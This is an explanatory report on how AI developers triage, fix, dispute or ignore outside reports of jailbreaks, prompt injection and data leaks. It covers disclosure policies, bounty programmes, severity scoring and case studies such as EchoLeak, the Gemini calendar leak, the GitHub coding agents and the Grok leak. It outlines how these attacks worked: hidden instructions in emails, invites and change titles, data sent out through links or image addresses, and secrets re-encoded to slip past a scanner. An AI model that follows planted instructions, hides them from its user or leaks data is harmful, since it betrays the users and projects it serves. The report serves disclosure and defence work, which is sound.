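# How AI developers respond when outsiders report safety flaws

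## What can a developer do with an outside report?

AI developers test their systems before release, but university researchers, security professionals, hobbyists and ordinary users still find faults afterwards. An outside report is a finding about an AI system from someone the developer does not employ, whether they tell the developer privately, post it or publish it in a paper. The developer then has to work out whether the finding is real, how much it matters and what, if anything, to change.

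### What people report

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a poison but give the explanation when a user puts the question inside a long piece of fiction. If the same technique also works for every other poison and for explosives, it is a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a whole class of blocked behaviour.

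In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them. The user is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. For example, a shopping assistant might read a product page and follow an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to recommend that product. Attackers sometimes use prompt injection for data exfiltration, which means moving a user's private data to someone who should not have it. An assistant with access to a mailbox might copy a bank statement into a message to a stranger. One report often describes both the injection and the exfiltration that results.

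An extraction attack uses queries to recover training data, model parameters or hidden reasoning from a deployed model. For example, someone might send a chatbot thousands of odd requests until it prints a real person's phone number from its training text. Some reports involve no attack, such as when a recruiter notices that a screening tool ranks the same CV lower under a different name.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common reporting form, calls all of these "flaws". It defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour that lets someone or something breach a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, even if nobody meant harm and no harm has happened yet.

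### From submission to publication

Software security had an established routine for handling such reports long before chatbots existed, and AI developers have borrowed much of it. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides the routine into discovery, reporting, validation and triage, remediation, public awareness, and deployment, when the fix reaches the systems people use.

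Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asks for one vulnerability per report, with its type and severity, its location, the steps to reproduce it, any code or screenshots that prove it, and the reporter's plans for publication. In return, Anthropic promises to acknowledge the report within three business days, check it and, if it agrees, fix the vulnerability "to the extent feasible", but sets no deadline for the fix. It also offers safe harbor, which generally means a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith. Anthropic's promise covers only legal action, and Anthropic alone decides who acted in good faith.

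The developer next triages the report, checking whether it is valid, in scope and severe, and deciding who should handle it. A report is in scope if the developer's published rules list that kind of finding among those it accepts or pays for. Anthropic's policy covers faults in its websites and servers but not adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic asks people to report jailbreaks to a separate email address.

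It can be hard to tell who is responsible for a reported flaw, because many AI products run on a model that another company makes. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a survey of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) point out that a flaw in such a product may lie in a model its vendor does not control. The same flaw may also affect several developers. Longpre and colleagues found that those who receive a report do not pass it on by default, so the finder has to notify each company separately.

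Then someone has to reproduce the fault. In conventional software, the same steps generally produce the same crash. A language model usually picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can work on one attempt and fail on the next. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, an engineer who tries it three times has about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of seeing only failures. It takes 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Piao and colleagues quote Meta as excluding issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced", a rule that suits crashes better than jailbreaks that work only some of the time.

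*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) therefore proposes that reports state how often the attack succeeded, along with the model's configuration, its memory state, the documents it had retrieved and the tools it could use. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version and the channel (the website, the programming interface or another company's product). Most of the 12 reporting systems in that comparison collect only the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Bias reports also need statistical evidence. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) stresses that a problem in a learned model has to pass a test of statistical validity, so the recruiter who tried one pair of CVs would need to try a few hundred to show bias.

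How severe a finding is decides its place in the queue. Software has an agreed yardstick, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Jailbreaks have none yet, and in mid-2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
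- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

If the first score is zero, the scoring stops and the finding counts as informational. Assessors may raise the resulting level but never lower it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability in widely used logging software. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, before any tool could find the vulnerability, but every scanner now detects it, so the same behaviour rates zero. A jailbreak's severity rating can therefore fall without anyone fixing anything, because other tools can now do what the jailbroken model does.

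Anthropic grades submissions to its paid jailbreak programme against an unpublished internal rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object to this in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They argue that the developer is grading its own work and has a reason to be lenient. Both submit such findings themselves, so they also have an interest in how submissions are graded.

The last steps are the fix and publication. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, often 90 days. The delay allows time to protect users before attackers learn how to exploit the flaw, and the deadline stops the developer from putting off action indefinitely. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* describes coordinated disclosure as gathering information from finders, sharing it with those affected, and telling the public about both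 the flaw and the remedy. CERT/CC has done this for software since 1988.

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports. A plain disclosure programme sets out the rules for reporting but pays nothing. Bounty terms usually forbid publication until the fix is out, according to BSA, a software trade group. Some AI bounties restrict publication even after that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that bar participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's express consent.

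A CVE is a public catalogue number for a software vulnerability, which lets users learn of the flaw and track the fix. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, hosts the CVE record for a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and manage code. Anyone running version 17.6.4 can see from the record that their version has the flaw and that upgrading to 17.6.5 fixes it. The flaw also affected two newer release lines, where it was fixed in versions 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. The record includes thanks to the bounty hunter who reported the flaw.

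### Why a model flaw differs from an ordinary bug

The GitLab case is straightforward because the flaw was in a product with version numbers. The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, and bias in a CV-screener does not obviously allow any of these harms. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVE numbers to technical security flaws that outsiders report in its products, using much the same three criteria. NVIDIA argues that CVEs should generally be issued for applications and software frameworks, not models. It considers memorised training data, bias and susceptibility to hostile inputs to be statistical properties of a model, which application developers must design around.

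Flaws in a model are generally harder to fix than flaws in conventional software. If a programmer forgets to check a password, a colleague can find the faulty line and correct it. No single line of code makes a model answer a question about poison when the question comes inside a story. That behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of text, is spread over billions of numerical parameters, and appears with some probability. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) contrasts software vulnerabilities, which engineers often close with small code changes, with doctored images that fool image classifiers, a problem on which researchers have made little progress in more than a decade. The paper also grants that conventional software has a few long-lived flaws nobody can patch. OpenAI states in its bounty rules, which Piao and colleagues quote, that model issues are not vulnerabilities "that can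 be fixed directly".

Piao and colleagues also present the opposite view, that a command that leaks customer data is a vulnerability whatever the mechanism, and that the user who lost the data will not care whether a database or a language model was at fault. That seems right about the duty to respond, but it does not make the flaw any easier to repair.

Tightening a safety classifier to stop a reported attack also nearly always blocks some harmless requests, a side effect that correcting a password check does not have. Many developers use such a classifier, a separate model that checks requests to the main model or its answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The developer chooses how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. A lower threshold stops more attacks but blocks more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its Claude Fable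 5 model, Anthropic says that a new classifier blocks one reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, but flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and covers only that technique.

### Fix, dispute, decline, ignore, restrict

A developer can fix the flaw. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run arbitrary code through its assistant. Piao and colleagues note, however, that Cursor's disclosure policy does not mention AI flaws.

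A developer can dispute the report, either by denying that the behaviour occurs or by accepting the facts and contesting their importance. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the large developers before release. Even with those contacts, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe developers who listen but dispute how severe the flaws are and decide alone when to fix them.

A developer can decline a report as outside what it handles, whether or not the finding is true. The reporter then at least knows not to expect the developer to act on it. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, one of Google's stated reasons for excluding jailbreaks is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session".

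If a developer ignores a report, the reporter can't tell whether anyone acted on it. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI, the company behind the Grok models, about a universal jailbreak, using the address the company gives for model issues. He included screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that he received only an automated reply. This is the reporter's account, and an outsider cannot rule out that somebody at xAI read the email and acted on it without replying.

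Finally, a developer can switch off a feature, withdraw a product or limit who may use it. It can also restrict the people who report flaws, since probing a model for harmful output breaks the developers' usage policies.

A developer can combine these responses, so one report can fairly be described as both rejected and fixed. When Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic disputed that the technique exposed any dangerous new capability but still trained the new classifier against it. In the meantime, it suspended the model for all users under a US export-control order.

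### How deep a fix goes

"Fixed" also covers a wide range of repairs. In an invented example, an office assistant reads its user's email, answers questions about it and can show clickable links in its answers. An attacker sends the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads and follows them. It copies a confidential sales figure from another email, adds it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server, and shows the address as a harmless-looking link. When the user clicks the link, the browser requests the address and the attacker's server logs the sales figure. A researcher reports the attack and attaches the email with the hidden instructions.

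The shallowest repair is an input-specific fix, which stops the reported prompt or technique but leaves the weakness that made it work. For example, the developer can add the wording of that email or the attacker's web domain to a blocklist. This quickly stops the demonstration, but the researcher can get it working again by rewording the hidden text or registering another domain.

A broader repair filters a class of inputs. A safety classifier now scans incoming mail for text that seems to address the assistant instead of the person, and catches most rewordings of the attack. If it stops 99 in every 100, an attacker who sends a thousand emails still gets about ten through and can study which ten. The classifier also quarantines legitimate mail, such as a colleague's note that says "ask your assistant to put this in the calendar".

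The developer may instead retrain the model on many examples of planted instructions, until it hardly ever follows instructions in an email it was asked to summarise. An attack that used to work 60 times in 100 might now work twice. That is a large gain, and it extends to at least some wordings nobody has thought of yet. But the user's request and the attacker's text still reach the model as one stream of words, so it can still confuse them, though less often. The assistant may also refuse when the user does want it to do what Anna asks in her email.

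Redesigning the product changes what the model's output can do without changing the model. The developer has the interface show a link only if it leads to a short list of approved sites. The hidden text may still work on the model, which may still write the sales figure into an address, but the user never gets a link to the attacker's server, even if the attacker rewords the email. The list has to be chosen carefully, because an approved site that forwards visitors to any address they ask for would allow the leak again. For the leak through links, this is a root-cause fix, a change that removes the weakness itself so that variants fail too. It is not a root-cause fix for the prompt injection, and if the same assistant can also send email, the attacker could try to get the data out that way.

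The developer can instead remove clickable links entirely. It then has no list to maintain and no forwarding site to worry about, but users have to copy addresses by hand, and a careless user could still paste the wrong one into a browser. The developer could go further and bar the assistant from reading mail from outside the company. That would keep out this attacker's hidden text, but the assistant could no longer help with most of the mail that users wanted help with.

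## Which findings do developers agree to receive?

Someone who finds a flaw needs to know where to report it and whether the developer will accept the report. Developers who provide this information usually do so in a published policy. Piao and colleagues found no earlier systematic study of how these policies treat AI flaws, and searched for the policies of 264 AI vendors.

### 264 vendors and 168 documents

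The researchers took the vendors from nine product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm. The lists cover products ranging from large models to coding assistants and data science platforms. The researchers looked for a security contact file on each vendor's website, searched the bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, ran web searches and checked the company's own pages. They found no way to report a vulnerability, not even an email address, at 96 vendors (36%). The other 168 had a document of some kind. About 40% of all vendors pay bounties, 16% have a disclosure programme that pays nothing, and 21 vendors give little more than a contact address. Only 8% of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

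The researchers divided each document into up to 15 standard parts, such as scope, rewards and response times, and extracted every passage about AI. Only 48 vendors (18%) had any such passages. Two researchers separately coded 100 of the 422 passages and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The lead author then coded the rest.

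Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explain what they want and encourage people to send it. Another 29 add AI products or attack types to an ordinary policy. The remaining eight, OpenAI among them at the time, kept AI issues out of the main programme but offered a separate, unpaid channel.
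- **Silent (115 vendors).** These have a policy or a contact address but do not mention AI flaws.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** This group includes the 96 vendors with no channel at all. Only seven vendors explicitly refuse AI reports, as Tripadvisor does.

The name "restrictive" is slightly misleading, since most of the group never stated a position. The boundaries between groups are also slightly unclear, because the 46 proactive vendors and the seven that refuse add up to 53, not 48.

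A silent policy is hard to interpret. Of the 115 silent vendors, 49 use an outside platform whose form lets the finder select a category such as prompt injection, but the finder can't tell whether the vendor will accept the report. Vendors may also do more or less than their policies promise. Cursor fixed a prompt injection despite its silent policy, whereas Barton-Cooper says he received only an automated reply when he wrote to xAI's published address.

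Of the policies that mention AI, 65% include a commitment on response or resolution times, compared with 31% of the others. The commitments range from a fixed limit of 90 days to a reply "as soon as possible". This doesn't mean that AI reports get faster treatment, because Piao and colleagues found that companies with more developed policies were more likely to mention AI. Anthropic's promise of three business days covers only the acknowledgement. In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products until October 2025, Google warned that reports might take more than a week to resolve and set no deadline. Google explained that its staff have to work out how a real attack would happen and what would motivate the attacker.

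### What is in scope

The policies mention particular kinds of AI flaw 140 times. Piao and colleagues counted how many of these mentions put the flaw in scope and how many put it out of scope. These are six of their 18 categories:

| Kind of finding | In scope | Out of scope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
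| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

There are only 11 vendors, so if two changed their policies on jailbreaks, the count would go from 3 to 5. Still, vendors clearly prefer findings that involve a customer's data or the vendor's own property to findings about what the model said. The categories also overlap. A prompt injection that copies a customer's files is also unauthorised access to data, so a vendor that excludes "prompt injection" by name might still pay for it.

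To see whether the policies match what goes wrong in practice, the researchers drew on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for 320 incidents involving the vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation another 15%, but only 5% of vendors accept reports about such content. The researchers also looked at 260 papers from four security conferences between 2020 and 2024. Like the policies, these papers concentrate on technical attacks.

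Both comparisons are biased by their sources, as Piao and colleagues acknowledge. The database relies heavily on press reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a data leak that somebody quietly fixed. Security conferences publish security papers, so those papers were always likely to resemble security policies. The database comparison does show that vendors' reporting programmes mostly exclude the kinds of harm the public hears most about, but it can't show that those harms are more serious than the technical ones.

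Policies also tend to come late. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft were the first vendors to put such attacks explicitly in scope, in 2023. The delay was shorter for prompt injection, which the work-management software maker Asana agreed to consider in 2020.

### Do the reasons for exclusion hold up?

Eight vendors exclude findings with no demonstrable impact, and seven exclude behaviour they expect from a model. Five mention poor reproducibility as a reason for exclusion, four mention low risk, and two say they cannot patch the flaw.

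The impact requirement is reasonable when a user talks a chatbot into being rude to that same user, but it works less well when the person at risk is outside the conversation. Google's point that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session is true of a rude poem, but if the model explains how to make a nerve agent, people outside the session could be harmed. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* argues more carefully that the effect on users is hard to assess when a jailbreak stays in one session, and adds that jailbreaks do have "real, negative effects". On this account, Google finds it hard to decide what a jailbreak report is worth but does not consider it worthless.

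"Expected behaviour" can mean that the vendor intended something or merely that it isn't surprised. For example, people expect language models to invent facts sometimes, but they don't want a travel assistant to invent a flight. In the vendors' favour, Piao and colleagues note that nobody expects a spell-checker to stop improving the grammar of an abusive letter. That comparison seems fair when a model tidies up the user's own text, but less convincing when the model writes the letter itself.

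Reports can be hard to reproduce. Google describes staff who fail to reproduce a report and can't tell whether they made a mistake, the reporter did, or the fault appears only once in a hundred attempts. An attacker can keep trying, so a flaw with a low success rate can still be harmful, which is another reason for reports to state the rate.

The weakest reason for refusing reports of a flaw is that it can't be fixed directly. Google itself has paid for reports of abuse risks, which it describes as "often inherent to product features." One of its examples is a way to post enough fake reviews on Google Maps, without detection, to change a business's rating. Google can't remove the review feature from Maps, but it can make mass fakery harder. Developers may likewise be able to make jailbreaking harder, even if, as Google suggests, a model has infinitely many jailbreaks.

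Google's practical argument about duplicates is better. It pays whoever reports a bug first, and it is hard to say whether two jailbreaks are the same bug. If 500 people sent in variations on one role-playing trick, Google would have to decide which of them had found something new. This is a good reason not to pay for each jailbreak, but Google could still read the reports without paying for them.

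For low-risk findings, GitHub says it accepts some risk as a trade-off between security and usability. That judgment may well be right, but outsiders can't check it unless GitHub publishes how it measured the risk.

### Changes to the rules since August 2025

The policy data end in August 2025, and several of the largest developers have since rewritten their rules. OpenAI has changed its rules the most. OpenAI's first bug bounty excluded model safety issues and directed them to a separate form, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

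In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for problems that can cause harm but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. It covers prompt injections that take over a user's agent (an AI system that acts on the user's behalf) and other harmful actions by agents. It also covers ways around account restrictions and leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information about its models' reasoning. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500 for a severe, consistently reproducible issue that comes with recommended steps or mitigations.

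A prompt injection qualifies only if it works at least 50% of the time. This is clearer than asking for "consistent" results, and it makes reports quick to check, since an attack that works half the time has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The threshold is high, though. If an attacker emailed hidden instructions to 10,000 people whose assistants read their mail, and the attack worked on one assistant in ten, it would leak data from 1,000 people, but its 10% success rate would be far too low to qualify.

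OpenAI keeps general jailbreaks out of scope, giving the example of one that produces rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. It may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". With the second condition, OpenAI returns to its old objection that it cannot fix model flaws directly. Even a very harmful jailbreak may have no discrete remedy if it exploits a general weakness in the model.

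OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through private programmes about biology. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for five questions on a newer model. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000.

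This format deals with most of Google's objections to jailbreak bounties. Everyone attempts the same questions, so OpenAI doesn't have to work out the impact of each entry from scratch. The main prize goes to the first person to finish, which means duplicates cause fewer disputes. And because only a universal jailbreak wins it, OpenAI doesn't have to pay the full reward for each of an endless supply of small ones. But OpenAI selects the participants, so few people can take part, and its 2025 and April 2026 terms put every prompt, answer and finding under a non-disclosure agreement. Google's slogan for its own bounties, by contrast, is "we buy bugs, not silence", although it asks for reasonable notice before publication.

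Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which runs on HackerOne, covers universal jailbreaks that get past Constitutional Classifiers, the safety classifiers that guard the company's more capable models. The programme began with invited researchers, and an earlier round offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in areas such as chemical and biological weapons. In a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic also invites reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media or forums if they draw out information about biological threats. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened its bounty for ordinary security flaws to the public in May 2026.

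Google still excludes jailbreaks. It published its first criteria for AI bug reports in October 2023, and a year later it said it was reconsidering the exclusion and planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks. When it launched a separate AI reward programme in October 2025, jailbreaks remained out of scope, as did prompt injections on their own. But SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists rewards of up to $20,000 for attacks that change a victim's account or data, and up to $15,000 for those that steal sensitive data. These rewards depend on the harm an attack causes rather than the technique it uses, so a prompt injection that has either effect should qualify.

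Google directs people with complaints about content to the feedback buttons inside its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), two Google executives, explain in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* that the buttons record the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This solves part of the reproducibility problem. They do not mention any reply to the person who pressed the button.

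Microsoft grades a flaw by what an attacker could do with it. Under its severity classification for AI systems (Microsoft, 2023), a prompt injection is Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data without the user doing anything, and Important if the user has to click something. The office assistant's leak through a clicked link would therefore be Important. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft calls the flaw a "content-related issue" and assesses it separately.

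These grades determine the payment. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's consumer AI assistant, pays up to $30,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code, but at most $8,000 for "inference manipulation", the category that includes prompt injection. Paying less for AI flaws is not typical of the industry. Of the 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws that Piao and colleagues found, 20 rewarded them like any other flaw, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

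Microsoft also usually pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, or for types of flaw for which it is already investigating broad mitigations, so someone who finds a new variant of a known prompt injection could go unpaid. In December 2025 it announced broader bounties. ITPro's *The Microsoft bug bounty program just got a big update* reports that Microsoft now pays for any critical flaw that affects its online services, even in another company's code, if no other bounty covers it. Under the Copilot rules, people should still report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI.

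### What companies promised governments

In 2023, many large AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US and UK governments about reports of safety flaws. In the shared US text, companies agreed either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties. A company can meet the second option by adding its chatbot to a list of eligible products, even if it then excludes nearly everything unsafe that the chatbot might write. Google's AI bounty fits the second option. The biology programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic come closer to the first, because they reward people for finding unsafe behaviour, but only in a narrow area.

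The UK government asked companies for clear, public and effective processes for receiving reports of model vulnerabilities. It counted jailbreaks, prompt injection and bias as vulnerabilities, and it did not ask companies to pay for reports. Each company wrote its own commitment, so the government's wording is a standard to compare those commitments with, not a promise that every company made.

An invitation-only contest does not meet that standard by itself, because most people who find a flaw cannot enter. A public channel for unpaid reports would meet it if someone acts on the reports. As described, Microsoft's arrangement looks closest to meeting it. Microsoft takes content-related reports through the same portal as security reports, and the finder selects "AI derived harm" as the type of impact.

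## How do vendors triage reports that an AI assistant can leak private data?

Vendors' policies favour reports of leaked data over complaints about what a model writes, but vendors still respond differently to similar leaks. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found such leaks in products from Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, GitHub and xAI. Microsoft fixed its leak and published a CVE. The researchers who found xAI's leak said it still worked eleven weeks after the report.

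### Three conditions for a leak

An assistant can leak private data if it can access the data, reads text an attacker wrote and can send data out. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and says such attacks had already turned up in a dozen products. Each condition is also an ordinary feature, since people want an assistant that reads their mail, including mail from strangers, and shows links and images. Removing any one of the three stops the leak, but users then lose that feature.

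EchoLeak, the attack Willison was writing about, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's work email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, showed that an attacker only had to send the employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an innocuous question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would then send the data when it requested the image. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but Willison explains that one approved Teams address forwarded requests to any other site. The hidden instructions could also tell Copilot never to mention the email.

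An assistant can also leak data without using a web address. In January 2026, The Hacker News described a leak that Miggo Security had found in Google's Gemini assistant. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini in its description. When the victim asks Gemini about their meetings, Gemini writes a summary of the private ones into a new calendar event and gives the victim a harmless answer. Miggo says many companies' calendar settings would let the attacker read the summary.

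Security researcher Aonan Guan found all three conditions in coding agents that run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated tasks when, for example, someone proposes a change to a software project. With Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, Guan attacked three agents: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes for security problems; Google's Gemini CLI Action, which works on reported issues; and Copilot Agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The private data were the project's API keys and access tokens, which work like passwords for software. The attacker's text was in the title of a proposed change, in an issue or in a comment. *Comment And Control* (Guan, 2026) explains that the agents then published the keys on GitHub in a comment or a file, so the attacker didn't need a server.

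The Grok leak started when a user asked xAI's chatbot to summarise a web page that contained encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. A filter that only scans text can't read encrypted text, but Grok can run code, so it decrypted the instructions and followed them. According to Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026), Grok then opened a web address containing the user's name, rough location, subscription tier and everything they had typed in that conversation. Adversa's headline refers to "chat histories", but its description covers only the current conversation.

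### Who is harmed, how many clicks and how reliably

Vendors may want to hear about a flaw only if it harms someone besides the person using it. Adversa tried its encrypted instructions on Grok and Gemini. On Grok, they let the owner of a web page take a visitor's data, and Adversa reported this to xAI. On Gemini, they gave the person typing the prompt restricted content, including how to build an incendiary weapon. Adversa didn't report this to Google because Google's rules exclude jailbreaks, so Google got no report of a technique that could steal data from another company's chatbot. By August the technique worked much less often on Gemini, but Adversa couldn't tell whether Google had changed its filters, its model or both.

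Vendors also want to know what data an attacker can reach. Guan's first report to Anthropic, in October 2025, showed that Claude would run a harmless command placed in the title of a proposed change. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic then asked whether the technique could also steal GitHub tokens or Anthropic's own API key. Guan showed that it could, and Anthropic raised the severity score only from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, both of which count as critical.

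The number of possible victims is harder to establish. By default, GitHub Actions withholds a project's secrets when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the project. This protects many projects from an attack through the title of a proposed change. Guan acknowledges the default but notes that some projects override it.

Triage also depends on what the victim has to do. Microsoft, for example, rates a leak that needs a click below one that needs no action. EchoLeak counted as needing no interaction, although someone had to ask Copilot a question to trigger it. That seems reasonable, because Copilot is for asking questions and the attacker could wait for one. Miggo likewise describes the calendar leak as needing no direct interaction, since the victim only has to ask about their own schedule.

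Requiring one user action instead of none can make little difference, because the action protects people only if it gives them a chance to notice that something is wrong. The Claude and Gemini coding agents could start as soon as the attacker submitted something. The Copilot Agent required somebody on the project to assign the attacker's issue to it, but GitHub's normal display hid the malicious instructions, so that person would see only an innocent request.

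Assessors can agree on how easy an attack is and still disagree about its severity. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the public record for EchoLeak, lists a severity score of 9.3 from Microsoft, whose product had the flaw, and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both assessors agreed that the attack was easy, needed no user interaction and could expose a great deal of confidential data. Microsoft's score was higher because it also counted some ability to alter data and damage beyond the component that contained the flaw, while the database counted neither.

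Finally, vendors check whether the attack works reliably. Guan says that GitHub first closed his report on the Copilot Agent as "Informative", a label for reports that need no action, because its staff considered it a known issue and couldn't reproduce it. He then took the product's code apart and found a list of the secrets that GitHub had programmed the agent to hide. The list showed that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of leak, and GitHub reopened the report. Most reporters would struggle to produce such evidence, especially for a model that runs entirely on the vendor's servers.

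Adversa published a video of the Grok attack and says it could still reproduce the leak on 19 August. But it gives no success rate, so readers can't tell whether the leak would meet a threshold like OpenAI's 50%.

### How the reports ended

The table shows how each vendor responded. For the coding agents, the last column gives the position when Guan published in April 2026.

| Product | Vendor's reply | Fix | Payment | Public notice from the vendor |
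| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Confirmed, rated critical | Fixed after about five months | Not reported | CVE |
| Google Gemini and Calendar | Not reported | Fixed, details not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Code Security Review | Confirmed, rated critical | Blocked one command | $100 | Warning in the documentation, no CVE or advisory |
| Gemini CLI Action | Confirmed | Added instructions to the agent's prompt | $1,337 | No CVE or advisory |
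| GitHub Copilot Agent | Closed, then reopened as a known limitation | Restrictions under consideration | $500 | No CVE or advisory |
| Grok | Acknowledged the report | Still working on 19 August 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |

EchoLeak has the fullest public record. Aim reported it in January 2025. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft first tried unsuccessfully to block the attack's routes through the affected apps. It reportedly had a fix ready by April but delayed the release after its engineers found more vulnerabilities in May. The CVE record fits this account, since Microsoft reserved the number on 9 April and published it on 11 June. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss thought five months was on the "very high side". A quicker release might have stopped Aim's demonstration but left the related flaws open, although Microsoft's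 customers remained exposed in the meantime.

Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had dealt with the issue before it affected any customers and was adding further defences. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no known exploitation, although it judged that attackers could automate the attack. Microsoft's statement confirms that the flaw was real, which matters because Aim sells protection for AI systems. Outsiders can't easily check whether anyone exploited the flaw, since the evidence would be in Microsoft's logs.

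Public information about the calendar leak comes almost entirely from Miggo. The Hacker News reports that the flaw "has since been addressed" following Miggo's disclosure, but its article includes no statement from Google and doesn't describe the change. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether, for example, Google made Gemini ask before creating events or only blocked Miggo's wording.

All three vendors of the coding agents confirmed Guan's findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. The payments bore little relation to the severity ratings. Anthropic rated its flaw critical, with a near-maximum score, and paid $100, whereas GitHub classified its flaw as a known limitation and paid $500. Anthropic's payment seems low, especially since Guan spent extra effort showing the company that he could steal keys.

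The fixes did little about the three conditions. Anthropic barred its agent from using the command that had listed the keys. Guan points out that another standard command reads the same information, although he told SecurityWeek that he hadn't attempted a full bypass after the change. By his account, this fix was input-specific. Google added "guardrail prompts" (further instructions to the model), but the agent kept the same tools. GitHub told Guan that the exposure was a known consequence of its system's design and that it was exploring ways to restrict it.

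GitHub had already built more protection than the other two vendors. It removed secrets from the process that ran the agent's commands, scanned the agent's output for secrets, and used a firewall to limit which sites the agent could contact. Guan got round all three. Other processes on the same machine still held the secrets, a simple re-encoding hid them from the scanner, and the firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, where the attacker would collect them. Guan proposes giving each agent only what it needs. An agent that reviews code may not need to run commands, and one that summarises bug reports doesn't need a token that can change the project. This would remove one of the conditions for some agents, but a coding agent that has to run commands and publish its work would still carry much of the risk.

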